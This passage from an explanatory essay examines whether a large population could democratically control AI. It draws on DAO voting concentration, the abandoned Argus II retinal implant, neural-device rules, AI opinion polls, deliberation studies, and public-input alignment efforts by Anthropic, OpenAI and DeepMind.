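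Other attackers have bought the votes they needed. *SoK* describes an attacker who bought 4% of Yuan Finance's tokens and passed a proposal that gave them control of its governance. At Venus, the author of a proposal to put a new team in charge promised $29 million in tokens to people who supported it. The survey also cites evidence that voters often change a result at the last moment, when others have no time to respond.

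### How few people decide

In a typical DAO, hardly anyone votes, so 4% of the tokens could be enough to take over the organization.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from 54 DAOs examined in October 2026. The study selected them from 7,864 organizations on a voting platform, keeping those that had made real proposals and had a token it could match to a market price. In the median DAO, votes cast on recent proposals came to 4.3% of all tokens. Someone who bought 4.4% could outvote everybody who usually takes part, as long as the quorum (the minimum vote that makes a decision valid) was low enough and nobody else turned up to vote against them.

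Token holders can also appoint a delegate to vote for them. Madhwal and colleagues had data on delegates for 52 of the DAOs:

| Measure | Median DAO |
|---|---|
| Share of delegated votes held by the largest delegate | 42% |
| Share held by the five largest | 89% |
| Share held by the ten largest | 98% |
| Number of delegates who together hold at least half | 2 |

In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could calculate this, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum. Such a delegate can't necessarily pass a proposal, because others may vote against it. The figures also count accounts rather than people, and one person may control several accounts. Large delegates may also disagree with each other, so this is evidence that a few accounts could decide most votes, but not that they work together.

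*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that in 7.54% of 872 DAOs (about 66), insiders such as the project's owners, administrators and developers had enough voting power on average to decide the results alone.

Musk might object that DAOs let people buy votes, whereas an augmented population could give each person one vote. This important difference would stop anyone from openly buying 30% of the votes. But people would still lack the attention to settle thousands of connected questions. They would want someone else to vote for them on most of these, and their AI extensions would be the obvious choice. If most of these extensions ran on two companies' models, control could be as concentrated as it is in the median DAO.

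*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that delegation, which was meant to get more people's tokens into the vote, often increases inequality. The voting website Tally lets people sort delegates by how much voting power they already have, but gives them little help finding one who shares their views. Popular delegates can become more popular because they appear at the top of the list. A better tool might ask people some policy questions and suggest delegates who agree with them, as Germany's *Wahl-O-Mat* does with political parties. Whoever wrote the questions would gain some influence, but people would at least choose delegates for their opinions.

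A bigger population may not spread power more evenly either. Among 28 DAOs with enough market data, Madhwal and colleagues found that those with a higher total token value tended to have many more delegates, but they found no clear sign that voting power was less concentrated in those DAOs. With so few DAOs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but nothing in their results suggests that growth alone solves the problem.

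### Delays, vetoes and emergency councils

DAOs have developed several defences against bad decisions. Madhwal and colleagues compare how nine established projects use them, and each defence has a cost.

| Defence | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of votes to make a proposal | It keeps out spam and forces people to find support early. | Wealthy holders and well-known delegates control the agenda. |
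| A high quorum | It stops a handful of voters from deciding for everyone. | The group may be unable to decide anything. |
| A delay before the software acts | People can inspect a decision and spot a trick. | Urgent repairs have to wait too. |
| A veto | Someone can cancel a harmful decision during the delay. | The same person can block a good one. |
| An emergency council | A few people can pause the system at once. | They have power that ordinary voters lack. |

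In 11 of the 54 DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total number of delegated votes, so no vote could be valid until more people took part. But where one delegate holds 42% of the votes, that delegate may be able to meet even a high quorum alone.

A delay between approving code and running it can prevent harm only if someone reads the code and someone has the authority to cancel it. Readers can use the delay to check whether the code does what the proposal promised. This is feasible for a payment, but it would be much harder for an update to an AI model, because people can't reliably predict a model's behavior by reading its code.

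A delay is also dangerous when the threat is urgent. If an AI that ran a city's power grid had to wait two days to respond to a failure, the city could be without power in the meantime. Projects therefore often add a faster procedure for emergencies, which attackers may also use. Beanstalk's rules let a large enough majority skip part of the normal waiting period, and its attacker used this rule.

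An emergency council is probably the most useful of these defences for controlling AI, and the hardest to reconcile with Musk's proposal. A small group that can stop the AI in seconds might prevent a disaster that billions of voters would notice too late. But if it can also keep the AI off, or decide what counts as an emergency, the population controls AI only when the council allows it. Madhwal and colleagues suggest looking at how council members get their positions, how long the council's powers last, whether outsiders can inspect its actions, and whether ordinary voters can replace it. A council that could only pause the AI for a day would be much safer than one that could also give it new instructions.

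Software that votes control may also depend on outside information. Many DAOs use "oracles", services that supply a blockchain with outside facts such as prices. A fair vote can still lead to the wrong action if the oracle reports a false price. An augmented population would depend on its AI in a similar way whenever it used the AI's reports to judge whether the grid was safe.

### When Second Sight stopped supporting its implants

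The voters in all of these cases could at least keep their eyes and brains separate from the system, but augmented humans couldn't, because they would vote through devices that a company had made and might have to maintain for decades.

More than 350 blind people have already had to rely on the American company Second Sight for their retinal implant, the Argus II, and had no vote on the product's future. The implant gave them a crude form of vision, using a worn processing unit that converted camera images into signals for electrodes in the eye.

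Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software* reports that the company assured patients in writing that it would keep up customer service and rehabilitation support while it moved on to a brain implant. It nearly went out of business in 2020. *Their Bionic Eyes are now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), an IEEE Spectrum investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, describes the experience of Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019 and was looking forward to a software upgrade. When he called his vision therapist early in the pandemic, she told him that the company had just laid off her and her colleagues and that he wouldn't get the upgrade.

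Another user, Jeroen Perk, lost his artificial vision in November 2020 when his external unit broke. He had no support from the company, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped a few times and shut down, according to an account quoted in Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*. By early 2022, Fierce Biotech reports, upgrades and repairs were no longer available and Second Sight was planning to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants. BBC's *Bionic eyes* describes the remaining support as limited.

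Doerr told Science Friday that "lifetime support" turns out to mean the life of the company, not of the user or the product. Second Sight apparently didn't want to harm anyone, but it ran short of money and changed its plans, as many young technology companies do. In his essay *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg asked what a company owes people when its devices become part of them.

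The Argus II case shows how easily users can lose a function they depend on. In Musk's collective, that function would include their share in controlling AI. If a company that supplied one billion of the eight billion members failed, an eighth of the electorate could lose its connection for reasons unrelated to any vote. The Argus II sent signals to the eye and didn't read thoughts, so the case isn't evidence about whether a maker could steer its users' opinions.

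### Who may update, read or switch off an implant

Regulators already limit what makers can do with neural devices, mostly to protect patients. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in brain interfaces, describes several of these rules and proposes others.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires device makers to specify which settings a learning algorithm may change by itself and which changes need new approval. The essay proposes that an algorithm that stimulates the brain should also stay within approved limits on voltage, frequency and pulse width, and that doctors should be able to restore any earlier approved version. Restoring an earlier version would help if an update made a device behave badly, but it would be less useful if the update changed how implants interpreted their users' votes, because it wouldn't undo what the AI had already done based on those votes.

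Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The essay also cites the EU's AI Act, which it says treats AI that interfaces with the body as high-risk and requires human oversight and rules for handling data. The essay proposes going further by requiring devices to decode brain signals on the implant or a nearby unit, so that only the resulting command leaves the person's possession. A company could then no longer collect everyone's raw brain data, but it would still supply the software that decides whether a signal means yes or no.

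The essay proposes limiting commercial devices to the brain areas that control movement, unless the user gives informed consent to wider recording. Today's best speech implants already work this way, detecting a person's attempts to speak but not their other thoughts. The limit would suit a population that voted deliberately, since each person would have to try to say yes or no. It would rule out more ambitious implants that learn what people want without asking them, except for users who consented to wider recording.

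Some devices that write to the brain already adjust their stimulation in response to brain activity, including experimental treatments that act on mood in people with depression. Nobody has shown that stimulation can change someone's opinion about a power grid, so the essay goes too far in claiming that there is no practical obstacle between stabilizing a patient's mood and nudging it for other purposes. But a person who feels calmer may judge a risk differently, so a collective would have good reason to forbid any change to stimulation settings just before a vote. It would also have to guard against hackers, because many implants receive software updates wirelessly.

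None of these rules, as the essay describes them, requires a maker to keep an implant working. A law could make companies set aside money for repairs, or release their software and designs if they stopped supporting an implant. People would also need another way to vote, such as a phone or a polling station, while their implants weren't working. That backup would give them very little say if the collective settled most questions before they could pick up a phone.

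## What people want from AI and how their views have been combined

Billions of people could disagree about AI and still make consistent decisions by majority vote, as long as their views fit along a single line. Surveys show where people agree and how far apart they are, but much less about whether their views fit along one line.

### Where people agree about AI

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll was run by AP-NORC, a polling center linked to the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% thought it extremely or very important for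 the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. Only about half felt that strongly about promoting innovation.

Other polls also find that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, with 2% choosing "too slowly" and 16% unsure. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 12 points more than AP-NORC found in September. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two polls may have asked slightly different questions.

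Speeds can be ordered from slow to fast, so a population could probably decide consistently by majority how fast AI should develop. The median American apparently wants AI to develop more slowly, but the polls don't show how much more slowly.

Feelings about AI differ between countries. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and that many were both.

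Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. The question doesn't measure how strong these feelings are, so someone who is mildly hopeful and mildly worried gives the same answer as someone who is thrilled and terrified.

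The gap between South Korea and the United States wouldn't make majority voting inconsistent if everyone's views fell on a single scale from cautious to eager. But people's caution may depend on what the AI is for. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a growing number of Americans see more harm than good from AI in daily life and education, but opinion on health care is divided. A parent who wants AI out of schools may welcome it in hospitals. Such differences could make majority voting inconsistent when one decision, such as a single budget for AI in public services, covers both.

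### What poll totals can't show

A discursive dilemma involves several connected questions, so a poll with a single question can't reveal one. Even two questions may not be enough.

If everyone agreed on when the government should pause new AI systems, majority opinion could still be contradictory. Suppose the agreed rule is to pause if and only if AI is developing too fast and human control should be a high priority. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% accepted the first condition and about 80% the second, so the share who accepted both could be anywhere from about 44% (64 + 80 − 100) to 64%. If it was 44%, a majority would accept each condition, but a majority would also reject the pause. If it was 60%, a majority would support the pause, and the published totals would be the same.

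The pollsters could work out the overlap from individual answers, but they would also have to ask about the pause itself and the test. People disagree about what would justify a pause, and some would want one for reasons that aren't on the list.

Polls that ask only for first choices can also miss cycles in majority preferences. When Ana, Ben and Carla chose among medicine, energy and space, each goal was one person's favorite, and the majority preferences formed a cycle. If Carla had ranked energy second instead of medicine, the poll results would be the same, but a majority would prefer energy to each of the other goals.

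Ratings of importance have a similar weakness, because someone can call human control, jobs and innovation all "extremely important" without deciding which should take priority when they conflict.

### Whether discussion lines opinions up

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings people's rankings closer to fitting along a single line. They used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, from electricity policy in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefing papers, spend a weekend discussing the subject and questioning experts, and then answer the same questions again.

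For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most people, meaning that these people liked an option less the further it was from their favorite. The measure is the share of people who fit the best order:

*S* = *m* / *n*

Here *m* is the number of people whose rankings fit and *n* is the sample size. With three options and no ties, *S* can't fall below two-thirds. A ranking fails to fit only if it puts the middle option last. At least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the people, so putting that option in the middle makes at least two-thirds of the rankings fit.

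On average, *S* rose by 10 percentage points. The table shows how the change depended on how much attention the issue had already received and how much participants knew at the end. (The last two columns leave out three of the seven low-attention issues, which had too few knowledge questions.)

| Earlier public attention | Everyone | More knowledgeable half | Less knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
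| Low (7 issues) | +14 points | +21 points | +13 points |
| Moderate (3 issues) | +12 points | +13 points | +10 points |
| High (3 issues) | −1 point | +8 points | −11 points |

The largest change came in New Haven, Connecticut, where 132 people discussed whether neighboring towns should share property-tax revenue. The share who fitted the best order rose from 52% to 80%, probably partly because the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

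People came to order the options along the same line, but they didn't agree on which was best. On nine of the 13 issues, their first choices were more divided after the discussion than before. They may have reached a shared view of what the dispute was about. For example, people who learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind power is expensive and clean, and gas is in between can put all three in the same order and still prefer different ones.

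This is good evidence that discussion can help, but it isn't clear that the discussions prevented any cycles. On all 13 issues, one option beat or tied with every other in majority votes both before and after the weekend, even on one where only 24% of people had fitted the best order beforehand. The discussions did change the winner on eight of the 13 issues, so an AI that took its goals from these groups would often have had to change them after one weekend.

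AI may now be a high-attention issue, at least in the United States, where Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers have featured in major election races. A weekend of discussion might therefore do little to line up people's views on whether to slow AI down. It might help more with questions that get less attention, such as who should inspect the software that runs a power grid.

Researchers also disagree about why discussion tends to bring people's preferences closer to a common structure. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) used computer simulations in which people could have several options tied for favorite. Discussion tended to have the same effect, but the paper argues that the usual explanation, that people come to share a view of the issue, doesn't carry over to this case.

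### From public votes to a model's rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to train a language model on rules that the public had helped to write. Anthropic already used constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to judge its own answers against a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organizations asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals.

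The researchers collected the votes with Polis, a website that sorts people into groups with similar opinions and looks for statements that appeal to every group. *C3AI* (2025) reports that they used the votes to select guidelines, then grouped and rewrote them by hand. According to the paper's own list of contributions, four people did this work.

Looking for support across groups can produce different results from counting votes. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example for Remesh, a similar platform. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another, the second ranks higher as common ground because its lowest support in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. If the parties are the same size, the first statement has 45% support overall and the second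 only 32.5%. The method protects the smaller group from a rule it strongly opposes, but it can lead to a rule that most people in each group don't support.

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list, and did about as well on language and mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic AI, but warns that the process is still a kind of majority rule.

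The public model was an experiment and didn't replace Anthropic's commercial model. But Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. People who won a vote also couldn't be sure it had changed the model's behavior. *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

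OpenAI instead started from its own rules, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it then surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the participants came from more than 50 countries and that their views matched the Model Spec 80% of the time.

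OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Participants could not overturn a rejection, however many of them supported the proposal. OpenAI also published the survey data, so outsiders can check what people said and try other ways of combining their answers.

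*Chain of Alignment* (2024) instead has the public choose broad objectives and experts write the detailed rules meant to achieve them. In a test on mental-health conversations, the process produced objectives that at least 96% of the US public supported. Such agreement is easier to reach on objectives than on rules. Nearly everyone wants an AI to help a person in distress, but people may disagree about when it should contact a doctor without that person's consent, a question this process would leave to the experts.

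### When an AI writes the group's opinion

Language models can also draft a statement for a group to endorse. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, from 2024, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Revel and Pénigaud describe how it works:

1. Each person privately writes down their view on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based partly on rankings they gave earlier on an unrelated issue.
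4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects four drafts.
5. The people rank these four themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. They write criticisms of the winner, and the process runs again.

In DeepMind's experiments, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Participants do vote in step 5, but only on drafts that an AI wrote and shortlisted by predicting their preferences. The AI effectively sets the agenda. A mistake in step 3 could remove the statement they would have liked best, and they would never see it.

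The groups had only about five members, and each member needed a personal prediction model. In principle, each group could send its statement to a higher-level group of five, and so on upwards. Eight billion people would need 15 levels. But if each group decided by majority, a side would need only three of the five members in a group, three of the five groups at the next level, and so on. Less than 0.1% of the population could then win if someone placed them in exactly the right groups.

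Another method, Generative Social Choice, produces several statements instead of one. With 100 people and five statements, it aims to represent any view that 20 people share. This gives a fairer picture of disagreement, but an AI that must either deploy a system or not still needs a single instruction.

Participants in that study liked statements a model wrote without the special procedure about as much as statements the procedure produced. So approval of a statement doesn't prove that the method behind it treated everyone fairly.

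Some researchers would ask people even less. Revel and Pénigaud cite a proposal to align powerful AI with simulated citizens' assemblies, and a study in which models predicted people's behavior with 85% accuracy after reading long interviews with them. A simulation might be an inexpensive way to test a policy, but it can't give people control because the real people never get to object.

### A judgment without an agent

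Revel and Pénigaud accept that these systems can produce collective judgments, but deny that the judgments belong to "a collective agent". They contrast the systems with citizens' assemblies, whose randomly chosen members meet over weeks or months, form bonds and take joint responsibility for their proposals. People who each type an opinion into an AI don't become a group in this way.

Revel and Pénigaud also base their argument on accountability. A group agent has to be able to explain its decisions and keep to a coherent position. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any statement, so the justification it gives may have nothing to do with why it chose a particular statement. People can see how a vote count treats them equally, but they can't see how a model weighed their words. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want to use the results as "compasses" that help people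 understand one another, and never as binding decisions.

This objection is strong against letting an AI write binding instructions, but weaker against public votes on fixed rules, because people could count the votes themselves. People could also discuss an AI's statement, adopt it through an ordinary vote and take responsibility for it. The agent would then be the institution that adopted the statement, and the AI would only have helped draft it.

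Konya and colleagues make the opposing case, that the "will of humanity" should be a target for powerful AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity should be able to choose its own future.
2. Choosing the goal of an all-powerful system amounts to choosing humanity's future.
3. So humanity should choose that goal.
4. A goal that departs from what humanity wants may prevent people from pursuing the future they want.

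They would apply the full will of humanity only to systems that affect everyone. A system that affects one city, such as Ana, Ben and Carla's power grid, should follow the will of the people it affects.

The argument is a good reason not to let a company choose the goal alone, but it doesn't show that humanity has a single goal. Konya and colleagues deliberately don't require humanity's will to be coherent, so majorities could still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

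Revel and Pénigaud think claiming to have found the people's will can be dangerous, because a government could use the claim to silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. After an openly imperfect vote, the losers can still argue that the result misrepresents what the people want. Konya and colleagues also call their definition an approximation at best, so they and Revel and Pénigaud disagree mainly about how much power to give such an approximation.

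### Consultation, with little control

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control". Cases where the public and the company disagree are the clearest test of this. An 80% match shows that OpenAI's rules were already close to participants' views, but those rules would have been the same without the survey. Participants could influence only the remaining cases, and OpenAI decided which changes to accept in those. Anthropic also decided what to take from its experiment.

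This is consultation, and it can do some good. OpenAI changed its rules, and Anthropic's experiment showed that a model trained on principles drawn from public input could work well. But the participants couldn't require a change or reliably check whether the models followed it.

The small samples are a lesser problem, because a truly random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is usually enough to identify the majority view among eight billion people, unless the vote is close. Connecting everyone through implants would make the count more exact, but it wouldn't require companies to follow the result.

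A company could give up some control by promising in advance to adopt any rule that two-thirds of a random sample supported, and by letting outsiders test whether its models followed the rule. The company would also have to let the public choose some of the questions, or people would control only the matters it was willing to put to a vote.
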